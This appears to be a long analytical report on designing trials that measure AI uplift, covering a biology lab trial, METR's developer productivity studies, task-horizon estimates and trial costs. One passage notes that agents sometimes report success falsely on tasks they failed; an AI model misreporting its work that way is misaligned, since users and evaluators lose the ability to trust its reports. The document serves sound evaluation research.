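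The most obvious difference is that participants in the laboratory had to turn an answer into physical work to succeed. On a written question, a model can supply the final answer, and most AI users asked for it.

The base rates were similar, at about 5% and 6.6%, but Zhang and colleagues scored hundreds of separate answers, while Active Site's primary endpoint gave one result per person. Success required completing three tasks, so if someone failed one, the endpoint did not reflect any help AI had given with the other two.

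Controls at a computer improved little over a session, so they had little chance of catching up with the AI group. But controls in the laboratory had eight weeks to practise and watch videos, and more than half succeeded at cell culture. A long trial can shrink the effect of AI when people can learn the task without it.

Even at a computer, people failed to benefit from much of the models' ability. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. The gap could easily be larger when the work also requires steady hands and the use of unfamiliar equipment. But we can't tell from the two trials how much of the difference in their results is due to manual skill, because their participants also differed. Some participants in the computer-based trial had experience testing AI models and writing prompts.

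Which result is the better guide depends on who does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a case that neither trial tested, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the computer-based result would be more relevant, although answering a test question correctly is still far from designing an experiment that works.

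## METR's software developer trials: participants who would not work without AI

In 2025, METR began two trials to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers, partly because faster programmers could speed up AI research itself. The trials did not study misuse, but they ran for months, and in the later one many developers refused to do part of their work without AI. Professionals who use AI every day often mind working without it, while the novices in the biology trials had little reason to. A long trial of trained biologists, of the kind Righetti wants researchers to pilot, could run into the same refusal.

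### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their own project.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid developers $150 an hour whether or not they could use AI.

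The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks were short, at about two hours each, so although the trial ran over a long period, it took roughly 490 participant-hours, or 31 per developer.

The endpoint was the time a task took. To allow for some tasks being bigger than others, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

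AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^b − 1. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, partly because they were, by chance, slightly bigger. After adjustment, they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

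### Why METR randomised tasks instead of people

Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancelled out, as they did for the ten people who alternated in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial. If METR had instead put eight developers in each arm, one unusually fast programmer could have shifted their arm's average.

The gain in power depends on how alike one person's tasks are. Suppose each developer does m tasks, and r is the correlation between the times of tasks by the same person. If AI affects everyone equally, a trial that randomises people needs more developers than one that randomises tasks, by this factor:

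(1 + (m − 1) × r) / (1 − r)

With 15 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.75, so METR would have needed 76 developers instead of 16. With a correlation of 0.05, it would have needed about 29. The lower figure is probably closer, because Becker and colleagues found that who did a task explained very little beyond what the forecast for that task already explained.

Sixteen developers are a small sample for judging how AI affects developers in general, and randomising tasks does not change that. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval ended only two percentage points from zero, so the result is close to the threshold for significance.

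Recht (2025) objects more fundamentally that one task can affect another. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. They might have done the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, and the AI tasks later, when tired, which would make AI look worse than it is. Recht would rather see a simple summary of the times than a precise estimate of speed-up. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers ordering tasks this way but couldn't rule it out. The objection is sound in principle, though tiredness would have to be quite strong and affect the two kinds of task quite unevenly to produce a 19% difference by itself. Recht also asked METR to release the data, which it has since done for both trials.

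### Fifty-seven developers at $50 an hour

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial and 47 were new. Developers again chose their own tasks and METR again randomised each one, but it now paid them $50 an hour.

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
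|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither late-2025 result is statistically significant, but they are not underpowered in the way Active Site's was. The width of the interval for new developers implies 80% power to detect a fall in task time of about 16%, compared with about 20% in the early-2025 trial. Only the result for the ten returning developers is very imprecise, because task time would have to fall by about a third for the trial to have 80% power to detect it.

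The returning developers' estimate is also more than two standard errors below the early-2025 estimate, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the change. But the early estimate covers all 16 developers, and the six who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

METR thinks developers probably got a bigger speed-up from AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much bigger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more bluntly describes this trial method as "now unreliable", because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

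### Losses before the coin flip

After the early-2025 trial, one participant said he was unlikely to take part again because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. By late 2025, this had become a common reason developers declined to join. One of the original developers, when asked to return, told METR that he wanted to help but was torn because he liked using AI so much. METR says the share of developers who felt this way had increased but gives no number, so it is hard to tell how much their absence matters.

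Among developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Both losses happened before random assignment, so the two conditions were still comparable. However, the trial measured the effect of AI only on tasks developers were willing to do without it, which tend to be the tasks where AI helps least.

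Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks to do. Eighty are ordinary and each take two hours by hand or 1.9 hours with AI. The other 20 are big but well suited to AI, and each take ten hours by hand or three with AI.

| Tasks submitted | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.60 | 2.12 | −41% |
| All but ten of the big ones | 2.89 | 2.02 | −30% |
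| Only the 80 ordinary ones | 2.00 | 1.90 | −5% |

If the developers withheld all 20 big tasks, a perfectly run trial would find that AI reduced the time taken by about 5%. With the same precision as METR's result for new developers, the confidence interval would run from a 16% reduction to an 8% increase, far from the true reduction of 41%. METR's equation, which averages percentage changes across tasks instead of adding up hours, would put the true reduction at about 25%, also outside the interval. Recruiting more developers who withhold the same kind of task would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

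For a safety evaluation this is a dangerous direction for the bias, because it makes AI look less useful than it is.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to estimate how much speed-up METR had missed. Across all developers, AI cut task time by about 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those AI had helped most. This gave a speed-up of about 20%, which TFD presents as a rough illustration.

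An adjustment that assumes developers withheld half their tasks could be too large or too small. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld, so half may be far too many. But if a developer refuses to do a task without AI, AI probably helps more with that task than with any task they submitted. Reanalysis can't settle this because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

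### Losses after the coin flip

Some developers in the late-2025 trial were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his. This differential attrition is more damaging than withholding tasks from the trial because it makes the finished tasks differ between the two conditions.

In the invented example, suppose the developers submit all 100 tasks and the coin splits the big and ordinary tasks evenly between the two conditions. The developers then abandon the ten big tasks they would have to do by hand. The remaining no-AI tasks are all ordinary and average 2.00 hours, while the AI tasks still include big ones and average 2.12 hours. AI appears to make people 6% slower, although it cuts the total time by 41%.

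Adjusting for the forecasts, as METR does, would remove the false slowdown. But with no big tasks done without AI left for comparison, the estimate would depend on the ordinary tasks and would again show a speed-up of only 5%.

When a developer abandons a task, researchers still have its description, forecast and assignment, so they can count the losses in each condition and check whether the missing tasks were bigger than the rest. They can't easily put bounds on the result, though, because a completion time has no upper limit. Bounds are easier to set for Active Site's cell culture task, where each missing outcome would have been either a success or a failure.

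The early-2025 trial had much less of this problem. Becker and colleagues had developers commit to completing every task once it was assigned, with or without AI. The developers still failed to finish seven no-AI tasks and six AI-allowed ones. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and said the AI rule was not the reason. Among developers with no unfinished commitments, AI-allowed tasks still took 21% longer.

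The finished tasks split unevenly, 136 to 110. A fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the split may be due to chance, but a few unreported refusals could also have contributed.

### Timing a task when several agents are running

In the early-2025 trial, developers reported their own hours, and METR could check them against screen recordings. On tasks with both a self-report and a recording, the slowdown was 24% by self-report and 25% by recording. Developers spent about 4% of their time on AI-allowed tasks waiting for the AI.

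By late 2025, many participants were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work alone for long stretches. Some did an unrelated task while they waited. They told METR that it was hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer starts an agent on each of two tasks at nine o'clock, gives each task 30 minutes of attention, and finishes both at ten. Each task would have taken an hour by hand. Recording the time from start to finish would suggest that AI saved nothing, because each task took an hour. The developer actually did two hours' work in one, which shows up if they record 30 minutes of attention for each task, but they have to remember how they divided the hour.

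In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng tried to estimate the time AI saves without asking anyone to work without it. She collected 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code by seven METR staff in January 2026. She measured each person's time by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed a message, regardless of how many agents were running. An AI model then estimated how long the same work would have taken by hand. The ratio of estimated time by hand to measured time ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and the person with the highest ratio had more than two main agents running at once on average.

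Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit because people choose to use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and some of the work was not worth doing by hand. The AI model also tended to overestimate how long people would take.

Counting windows avoids double counting over a day, but it doesn't divide the time between tasks, which a trial that randomises tasks requires. The problem is worse if a developer does a no-AI task while an agent works on an AI-allowed one. This strengthens Recht's objection, because both conditions then occur in the same hour. Deng suggests that future trials let people work on several tasks at once, or give them larger tasks that they can split among agents. METR's one-at-a-time design may have understated what AI can do.

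Task time also doesn't measure the whole effect of AI. Some developers in the late-2025 trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, differed between the conditions.

### Would METR's remedies work?

METR has proposed several changes, the first being shorter, more intensive experiments. Developers might be more willing to work without AI for a few days than for a few months, and researchers could watch them closely enough to record times accurately and notice abandoned tasks. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a five-day study, half the participants worked without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in a supervised session on the first day. Everyone had it for the session on the last day, so nobody had to give it up for long.

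Shortening the trial to a few supervised days would improve compliance, but it would still leave out some of the work that developers withheld from METR. That work included tasks that would take 20 hours by hand, which would not fit into so short a trial.

Higher pay would probably help. METR cut its rate by two-thirds just as AI tools were improving, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes in its data, although its interviews suggest that the tools mattered more. Hourly pay already gives developers more money for tasks that take longer without AI, but at least one developer still avoided 20-hour tasks, which would pay $1,000 at $50 an hour. A bonus for each finished no-AI task would target the problem more directly, but Becker and colleagues had rejected bonuses for finished tasks because developers might split up their work or lower their standards.

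The most direct way to prevent participants from withholding tasks is for researchers to set the tasks themselves, as earlier trials did. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote the same basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. Google's trial in *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024) also used one set task and found a 21% speed-up. It offered AI training to everyone, including the control arm, as an incentive to take part.

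The drawback is that the task is less realistic. Becker and colleagues point out that building a basic web server is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of what AI models saw in training. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) adds that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more of their own work done. That objection matters less in a misuse trial, where the researchers would set the task anyway and want to know whether people can do it at all.

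The remaining option is to randomise people, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would make concurrent agents much easier to handle, since researchers could measure a person's whole week instead of dividing it between tasks. Collecting task lists before assignment would also give developers less chance to tailor their tasks to the condition. But METR expects more developers to refuse, because half the participants would lose AI entirely, and the trial would have less power. People who joined hoping for the AI arm might leave when they didn't get it, which would turn a loss before assignment into differential attrition. Active Site reduced that risk by accepting only applicants willing to be in either arm, but a developer trial that did so today might exclude the heaviest AI users, whom METR most wants to study.

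A fixed set of tasks, good pay and a compressed schedule look like the best combination for measuring what AI can do for skilled people. A trial designed this way would still miss anyone who refuses to work without AI, whatever the pay.

### What METR has published since February 2026

METR does not appear to have published another developer trial. Its *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, contains none up to mid-November 2026, and its home page still featured the early-2025 trial in December. METR's newer estimates come from surveys and records of ordinary work.

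METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR prefers the value questions because people using AI take on quick, minor jobs that they would otherwise skip. METR's staff, who knew about the early-2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

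The same survey asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical. It suggests improving the survey by actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. That would come close to a randomised trial, and would measure how much pay people would give up to avoid working without AI.

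In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated that AI coding agents at least doubled what individual researchers achieved. Kwa combined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI with an economic model of how researchers divide their time between coding and other work. This method avoids refusal because nobody has to give up AI, but it has no control arm and depends on code output being a good measure of work. Code output may be a poor measure. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which lines of code rose by 741% with AI agents that worked alongside the developer, while software releases rose by only 20%.

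METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic includes much higher productivity estimates. Staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

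A trial could show how accurate such answers are. METR knows of only one trial that has compared developers' own estimates with their measured times. In that one, the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. Nobody has repeated the comparison with 2026 tools.

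## Growing agent task horizons and how long a session must be

Some of METR's developers held back long jobs that an AI agent could do quickly. A trial with tasks hard enough to test such an agent may need control participants willing to work for days or weeks. Trials may therefore have to get longer as agents improve, depending on the task horizon, which is the usual measure of agent progress, and on what the trial is meant to find out.

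### How METR measures a task horizon

A task horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a fixed set, most of it software work. Where it has timed people, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is:

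P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a b of 0.8 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert about two hours, and at 28% of those that take 40 hours.

The formula does not include the agent's own running time, so an agent's horizon would be 12 hours whether it finished a 12-hour task in forty minutes or ran all night.

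### Twelve hours, give or take a lot

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
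|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 |

The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). The interval is so wide because METR can only locate a 50% point if the agent fails enough of the harder tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

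The human times are a weak point even where METR has them. Averaging only the successful attempts leaves out anyone who ran out of time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect growth. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate too.

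Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

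The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than any of this. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to different machine-learning tasks and gives Opus 4.6 about 38 hours (interval 22 to 62), three times METR's figure. The numbers are much lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, even with newer models than Opus 4.6.

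In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin highlights differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR itself had listed. A program can score every METR task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance goes too far, since OpenAI's success rates on messier work also doubled or more in seven months. Still, these differences make a published horizon a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular trial's task, and running the agent on that task beforehand costs little.

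### What happens to the models before a trial is published

Active Site held its first session on 26 June 2025 and published its paper on 18 February 2026, 237 days later. If task horizons double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(237/d) over that time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 237 days |
|---|---|
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 2.3 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.5 times |
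| 89 days (since 2024) | 6.3 times |

The measured horizons are consistent with the faster rates. In METR's revised estimates, o3 had the longest horizon of the models available when the trial began, at two hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon six times as long. On the WeirdML tasks, the horizon grew only about threefold from o3-pro to Opus 4.6. These horizons are for computer work, and help with laboratory work may not have improved by the same factor.

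The eight weeks in the laboratory account for little of the ageing. They took 57 of the 237 days. If task horizons doubled every 131 days, they would have grown by 35% in those eight weeks and by a factor of 2.6 in the 180 days between the last session and publication. Doing the laboratory work in one week would have saved about 50 days, and a faster write-up could have saved far more.

The pace may also have increased since then. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews, METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to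 2.8). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI doing research. The blogger thezvi quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. If the doubling time for horizons fell by half, from 89 days to about 45, horizons would grow nearly fortyfold in 237 days. This is not a forecast, because Anthropic's index does not measure horizons and some of the gains are in internal models that no trial participant could use.

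### The control arm sets the hours

Extending METR's trend from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have put the horizon at 40 hours sometime between July and September 2026, so a current agent might succeed about half the time on a hypothetical task that takes an expert 40 hours.

A novice directing the agent could finish in a day or two. If novices without AI take three times as long as an expert's 40 hours, a control participant needs 120 hours, or 30 four-hour sessions, which takes six weeks at five sessions a week. If the researchers want to see what controls can do, the trial must last that long however fast the agent is, and the agent-assisted arm will be idle for most of it.

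The threefold slowdown is a guess. The real figure could be much higher, or have no limit, since some novices would never finish. Measuring it requires a pilot long enough for at least some controls to finish.

If designers always chose a task at the edge of the current horizon, and the horizon doubled every 131 days, the 40-hour task would become a 276-hour task within a year. Each control would then need about 830 hours, which is more than 41 weeks at five four-hour sessions a week.

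In a misuse trial, the threat determines the task, so the task doesn't have to get longer as agents' task horizons grow. If the task is making a virus, a novice in the control group needs the same number of hours however much agents improve. Only a trial that tries to find the limit of what an agent makes possible has to keep moving to longer tasks.

Dividing the hours into sessions has its own cost, because people need time to find their place again. Suppose each session loses half an hour to this, and a control needs 120 hours of useful work:

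| Session length | Sessions needed | Participant-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80 | 160 |
| 4 hours | 35 | 140 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 128 |

Doubling the session from two hours to four saves 20 hours per person, but doubling it again to eight saves only 12. A full-day session also excludes people who have classes or jobs.

Agents make session hours harder to count because they can keep working after the participant stops. A participant who works from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and leaves the agent running until 9 the next morning has used four participant-hours and 24 agent-hours. Researchers have to decide whether to allow this and report their decision. Forbidding it makes hours easier to compare between the two arms but makes the trial less realistic, because a real user would let the agent run.

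### Slow controls and early endings

If the researchers stop before 120 hours, they have to treat the times of controls who haven't finished as censored, as Active Site did with its dropouts.

To see how this affects the result, suppose everyone would eventually finish, with a median time of 120 hours for controls and 12 hours for agent-assisted novices. Suppose also that times in each arm follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about one person in six taking more than twice the median.

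| Hours allowed | Controls who finish | AI arm who finish | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | almost none | 28% | too large to estimate |
| 40 | 6% | 96% | 17 |
| 120 | 50% | nearly 100% | 2.0 |
| 240 | 84% | 100% | 1.2 |

AI makes people ten times as fast in every row, but the risk ratio can take almost any value. A trial lasting a single eight-hour day, with fewer than 30 people per arm, would have 80% power to show that AI helps. So longer task horizons don't require longer trials if the only question is whether AI has an effect. An agent strong enough to finish quickly makes that question easier to answer.

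The eight-hour trial can't show whether AI speeds people up or lets them do a task they otherwise couldn't. After 40 hours, 6% of these controls have finished. At that point they would look the same as a second group in which 6% of people can do the task and the rest never will. AI saves a patient person in the first group a few weeks, but it gives most people in the second a new ability, which is much more worrying for safety. No statistical method can separate the two cases from 40 hours of data, because they differ only in what happens later. Methods that allow for censoring can still give a valid lower limit, such as "the median control takes more than 40 hours", but anything beyond that depends on an assumption about the shape of the completion curve.

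Half of the controls in the first group still haven't finished after 120 hours. To let 90% of them finish, the researchers would have to allow about 290 hours, or 73 four-hour sessions. A typical control therefore needs six weeks, and the slowest 10% need more than fourteen.

Short trials can also end before participants in the AI arm have time to retry failed attempts. The agent with the 12-hour horizon, for example, has a 28% chance of completing the 40-hour task. If each attempt takes two hours, an afternoon leaves time for one or two. With time for five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 80%. The real gain would be smaller, since an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. It also depends on the novice noticing that an attempt has failed, and many won't, particularly when the agent reports success. A trial that ends when the agent reports that it has finished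 will miss both false reports of success and recoveries from failed attempts.

Much of the delay in real projects comes from outside the core task. People install software, order the wrong supplies and redo work that went wrong. Trial designers who fit a task into one session usually do so by preparing the software and supplies in advance. If an agent would have handled this setup for its user, the preparation may help the control group more than the AI group, which would make the measured effect of AI too small.

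### When controls almost never succeed

On some tasks the control arm's exact success rate hardly matters. Suppose that none of Active Site's 76 controls had finished the core tasks. (In fact five did.) The highest true success rate p that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time solves this equation:

(1 − p)^76 = 0.05

The answer is 3.9%. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of people gives almost the same figure. The usual two-sided 95% interval is a little stricter and would end at 4.7%.

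If 20 of the 77 people in the AI arm had then succeeded, their rate would be 26%. The interval would start at about 17%, more than four times the 3.9% upper limit for controls. That would be enough to conclude, without a longer trial, that AI had made a large difference within the time allowed.

The argument fails when the AI arm rarely succeeds. Four successes in the AI arm against none in the other would give a one-sided p-value of 0.06, and five would give 0.03. At such low rates, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the base rate is 1% or 4%, and an upper limit of 4% is consistent with both. Active Site's result was in this range.

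A low absolute success rate in the AI arm is reassuring even without a control arm. Uplift in percentage points can't exceed that rate, because the control arm's rate can't fall below zero. If none of 76 agent-assisted novices succeeded, uplift would be below about 4 points whatever the controls did, and the researchers wouldn't have needed a control arm to establish that limit. They could have spent the money on more people for the AI arm, or on more time, since the limit applies only to the hours people worked.

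### One student and an agent, for almost a year

Unlike the large trials, Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice for almost a year. The novice, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student with about six years of vocational experience in running and engineering computer systems. The student's only background in security was one university course.

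The student used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework in which language models operate security tools. After setting it up, the student worked through five practice challenges from one competition and then five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which people solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. The student kept logs throughout and wrote a structured reflection at the end, which the other author analysed.

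For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the Austrian challenges about how long the challenges took them. They ran no significance tests, reasoning that one person is neither a sample nor an average, and reported only where the student's results fell among the others'.

The study found that the agent made it easier to get started by giving the student an overview and a structure to follow. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The study also raised concerns about trust in the agent and dependence on it.

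The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI because many of the 29 had used it too. More than half used AI tools for automation, about half gave individual tasks to AI, and only 31% reported no experience working with it. They also had far more practice than the novice, with most describing themselves as intermediate or better. If a single novice succeeds at a task, that shows a novice can do it but not how often novices would, since the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

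The study's year-long duration also caused problems. Schachner and Wachter began at the end of 2024, and by the following summer the framework's developers had split it into an open and a proprietary branch. At a doubling time of 131 days, agents' task horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. The study's most lasting contribution is its record of how a beginner divides the work with an agent, which a count of successes would leave out.

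### Comparing one generation of AI with the next

Active Site could still find people willing to spend eight weeks in a laboratory without AI, but METR found that people willing to work without it are becoming scarce in software. OpenAI's researchers also value their agents highly. When asked what they would trade to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

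The essay *Cyborg evals* adds that the engineers who do agree have lost practice. It estimates that a task that took engineers 8 hours in 2024 would take them 20 today, but it cites no data. With that slowdown, the 40-hour task would take even a professional in the control arm 100 hours. If METR retimed its tasks on such engineers, every task horizon would also become two and a half times as long, with no change in the agents. Recruiting engineers who have never used AI would avoid this problem, but they are hard to find and no longer typical.

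The essay proposes comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next. Nobody has to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part and much of the reason for dropping out. Researchers could also hide which model each participant had.

In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

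The design addresses several problems from METR's developer trials. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because METR chose the only one. Counting active human time excludes the hours when the agent worked alone. Because a script can always be made faster, participants don't simply count as failures when the eight hours end, and the researchers can compare performance at every point before then.

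A graded outcome like this is nearly essential, because the difference between two generations of AI will usually be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without AI, 30% with the older model and 40% with the newer one. By the standard formula, comparing the newer model with no AI takes roughly 20 people per arm, while comparing it with the older model takes about 353.

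The 1.8 ratio compares two models and doesn't measure how much either of them helps. Researchers could link several such comparisons by multiplying the ratios, if similar people do similar tasks each time. But if each ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product of four independent ratios is uncertain by a factor of about 2.25. This method also needs an old model that is still available, and METR could not rerun some models for its January update because their developers had withdrawn them.

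A worse problem for safety decisions is that a developer might clear each new model because it was only slightly more helpful than the one before. If each generation raised novices' success rate by a quarter, too little for most trials to detect, six generations would nearly quadruple it without any trial showing a clear increase. At least one comparison therefore has to be with people who have no AI, or with an absolute limit on the success rate.

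*Cyborg evals* also suggests testing whether a person using a model still does better than the model alone. According to the essay, people working with computers outplayed computers alone at chess from 2005 to 2007, but had no advantage by 2017. On one biology test, models alone already did better than Scale AI and SecureBio's novices did with them. Once the person adds nothing to a computer-based task, researchers can measure the AI arm's success rate by running the agent alone, as many times as their budget allows, and need to schedule sessions only for the control group.

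## What longer trials cost and how designers can recover power

Even when an agent can stand in for the AI arm, researchers still have to pay people in the control arm to work for as long as the task takes. Active Site's eight-week trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, so each participant-hour cost about $84.

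Adding a participant would have cost much less than $12,400. Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed, because the team had to design the tasks, get ethical approval and run a laboratory whether 50 people came or 150. If the trial paid what Mercor's advert offered, wages and bonuses came to roughly $500,000, a little over a quarter of the total.

Righetti adds that once participants are in place, giving them another AI model is easy. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, as in Active Site's trial, but then nobody can tell which model helped. Testing a second model separately requires a third arm. At the planned success rates, splitting Active Site's 153 participants three ways would have cut the power of each comparison from about 91% to about 79%.

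### Four people for more than a year

Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people good at operations. Eight weeks of laboratory work took four people's full attention for over a year. He expects later trials to be quicker because the team has learned how to run one, though each new kind of task will bring new problems.

Righetti also argues that the trial's price is comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial cost nearly five times as much as the first and about two-thirds as much as the second. A benchmark is much cheaper to rerun, but he points out that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. A trial's result also goes out of date.

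### A simple budget

A trial's cost can be written as:

total cost = F + n × (r + c × h)

F is the fixed cost, n is the number of participants, r is the cost of recruiting and training each one, c is the cost of each hour they work, and h is the number of hours.

METR's post doesn't break down the $1.9 million, so I invented figures that add up to about that total. Suppose the fixed cost is $1.18 million, recruitment and training cost $1,000 per person, and each hour costs $25. A participant who works 148 hours then adds $4,700 to the total, well under half the average of $12,400 per participant.

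The team could instead have recruited 306 people for 74 hours each. The participant-hours would be the same, but recruiting and training another 153 people would raise the total cost from $1.90 million to $2.05 million. The laboratory would also need twice the space, unless the team ran two groups one after the other.

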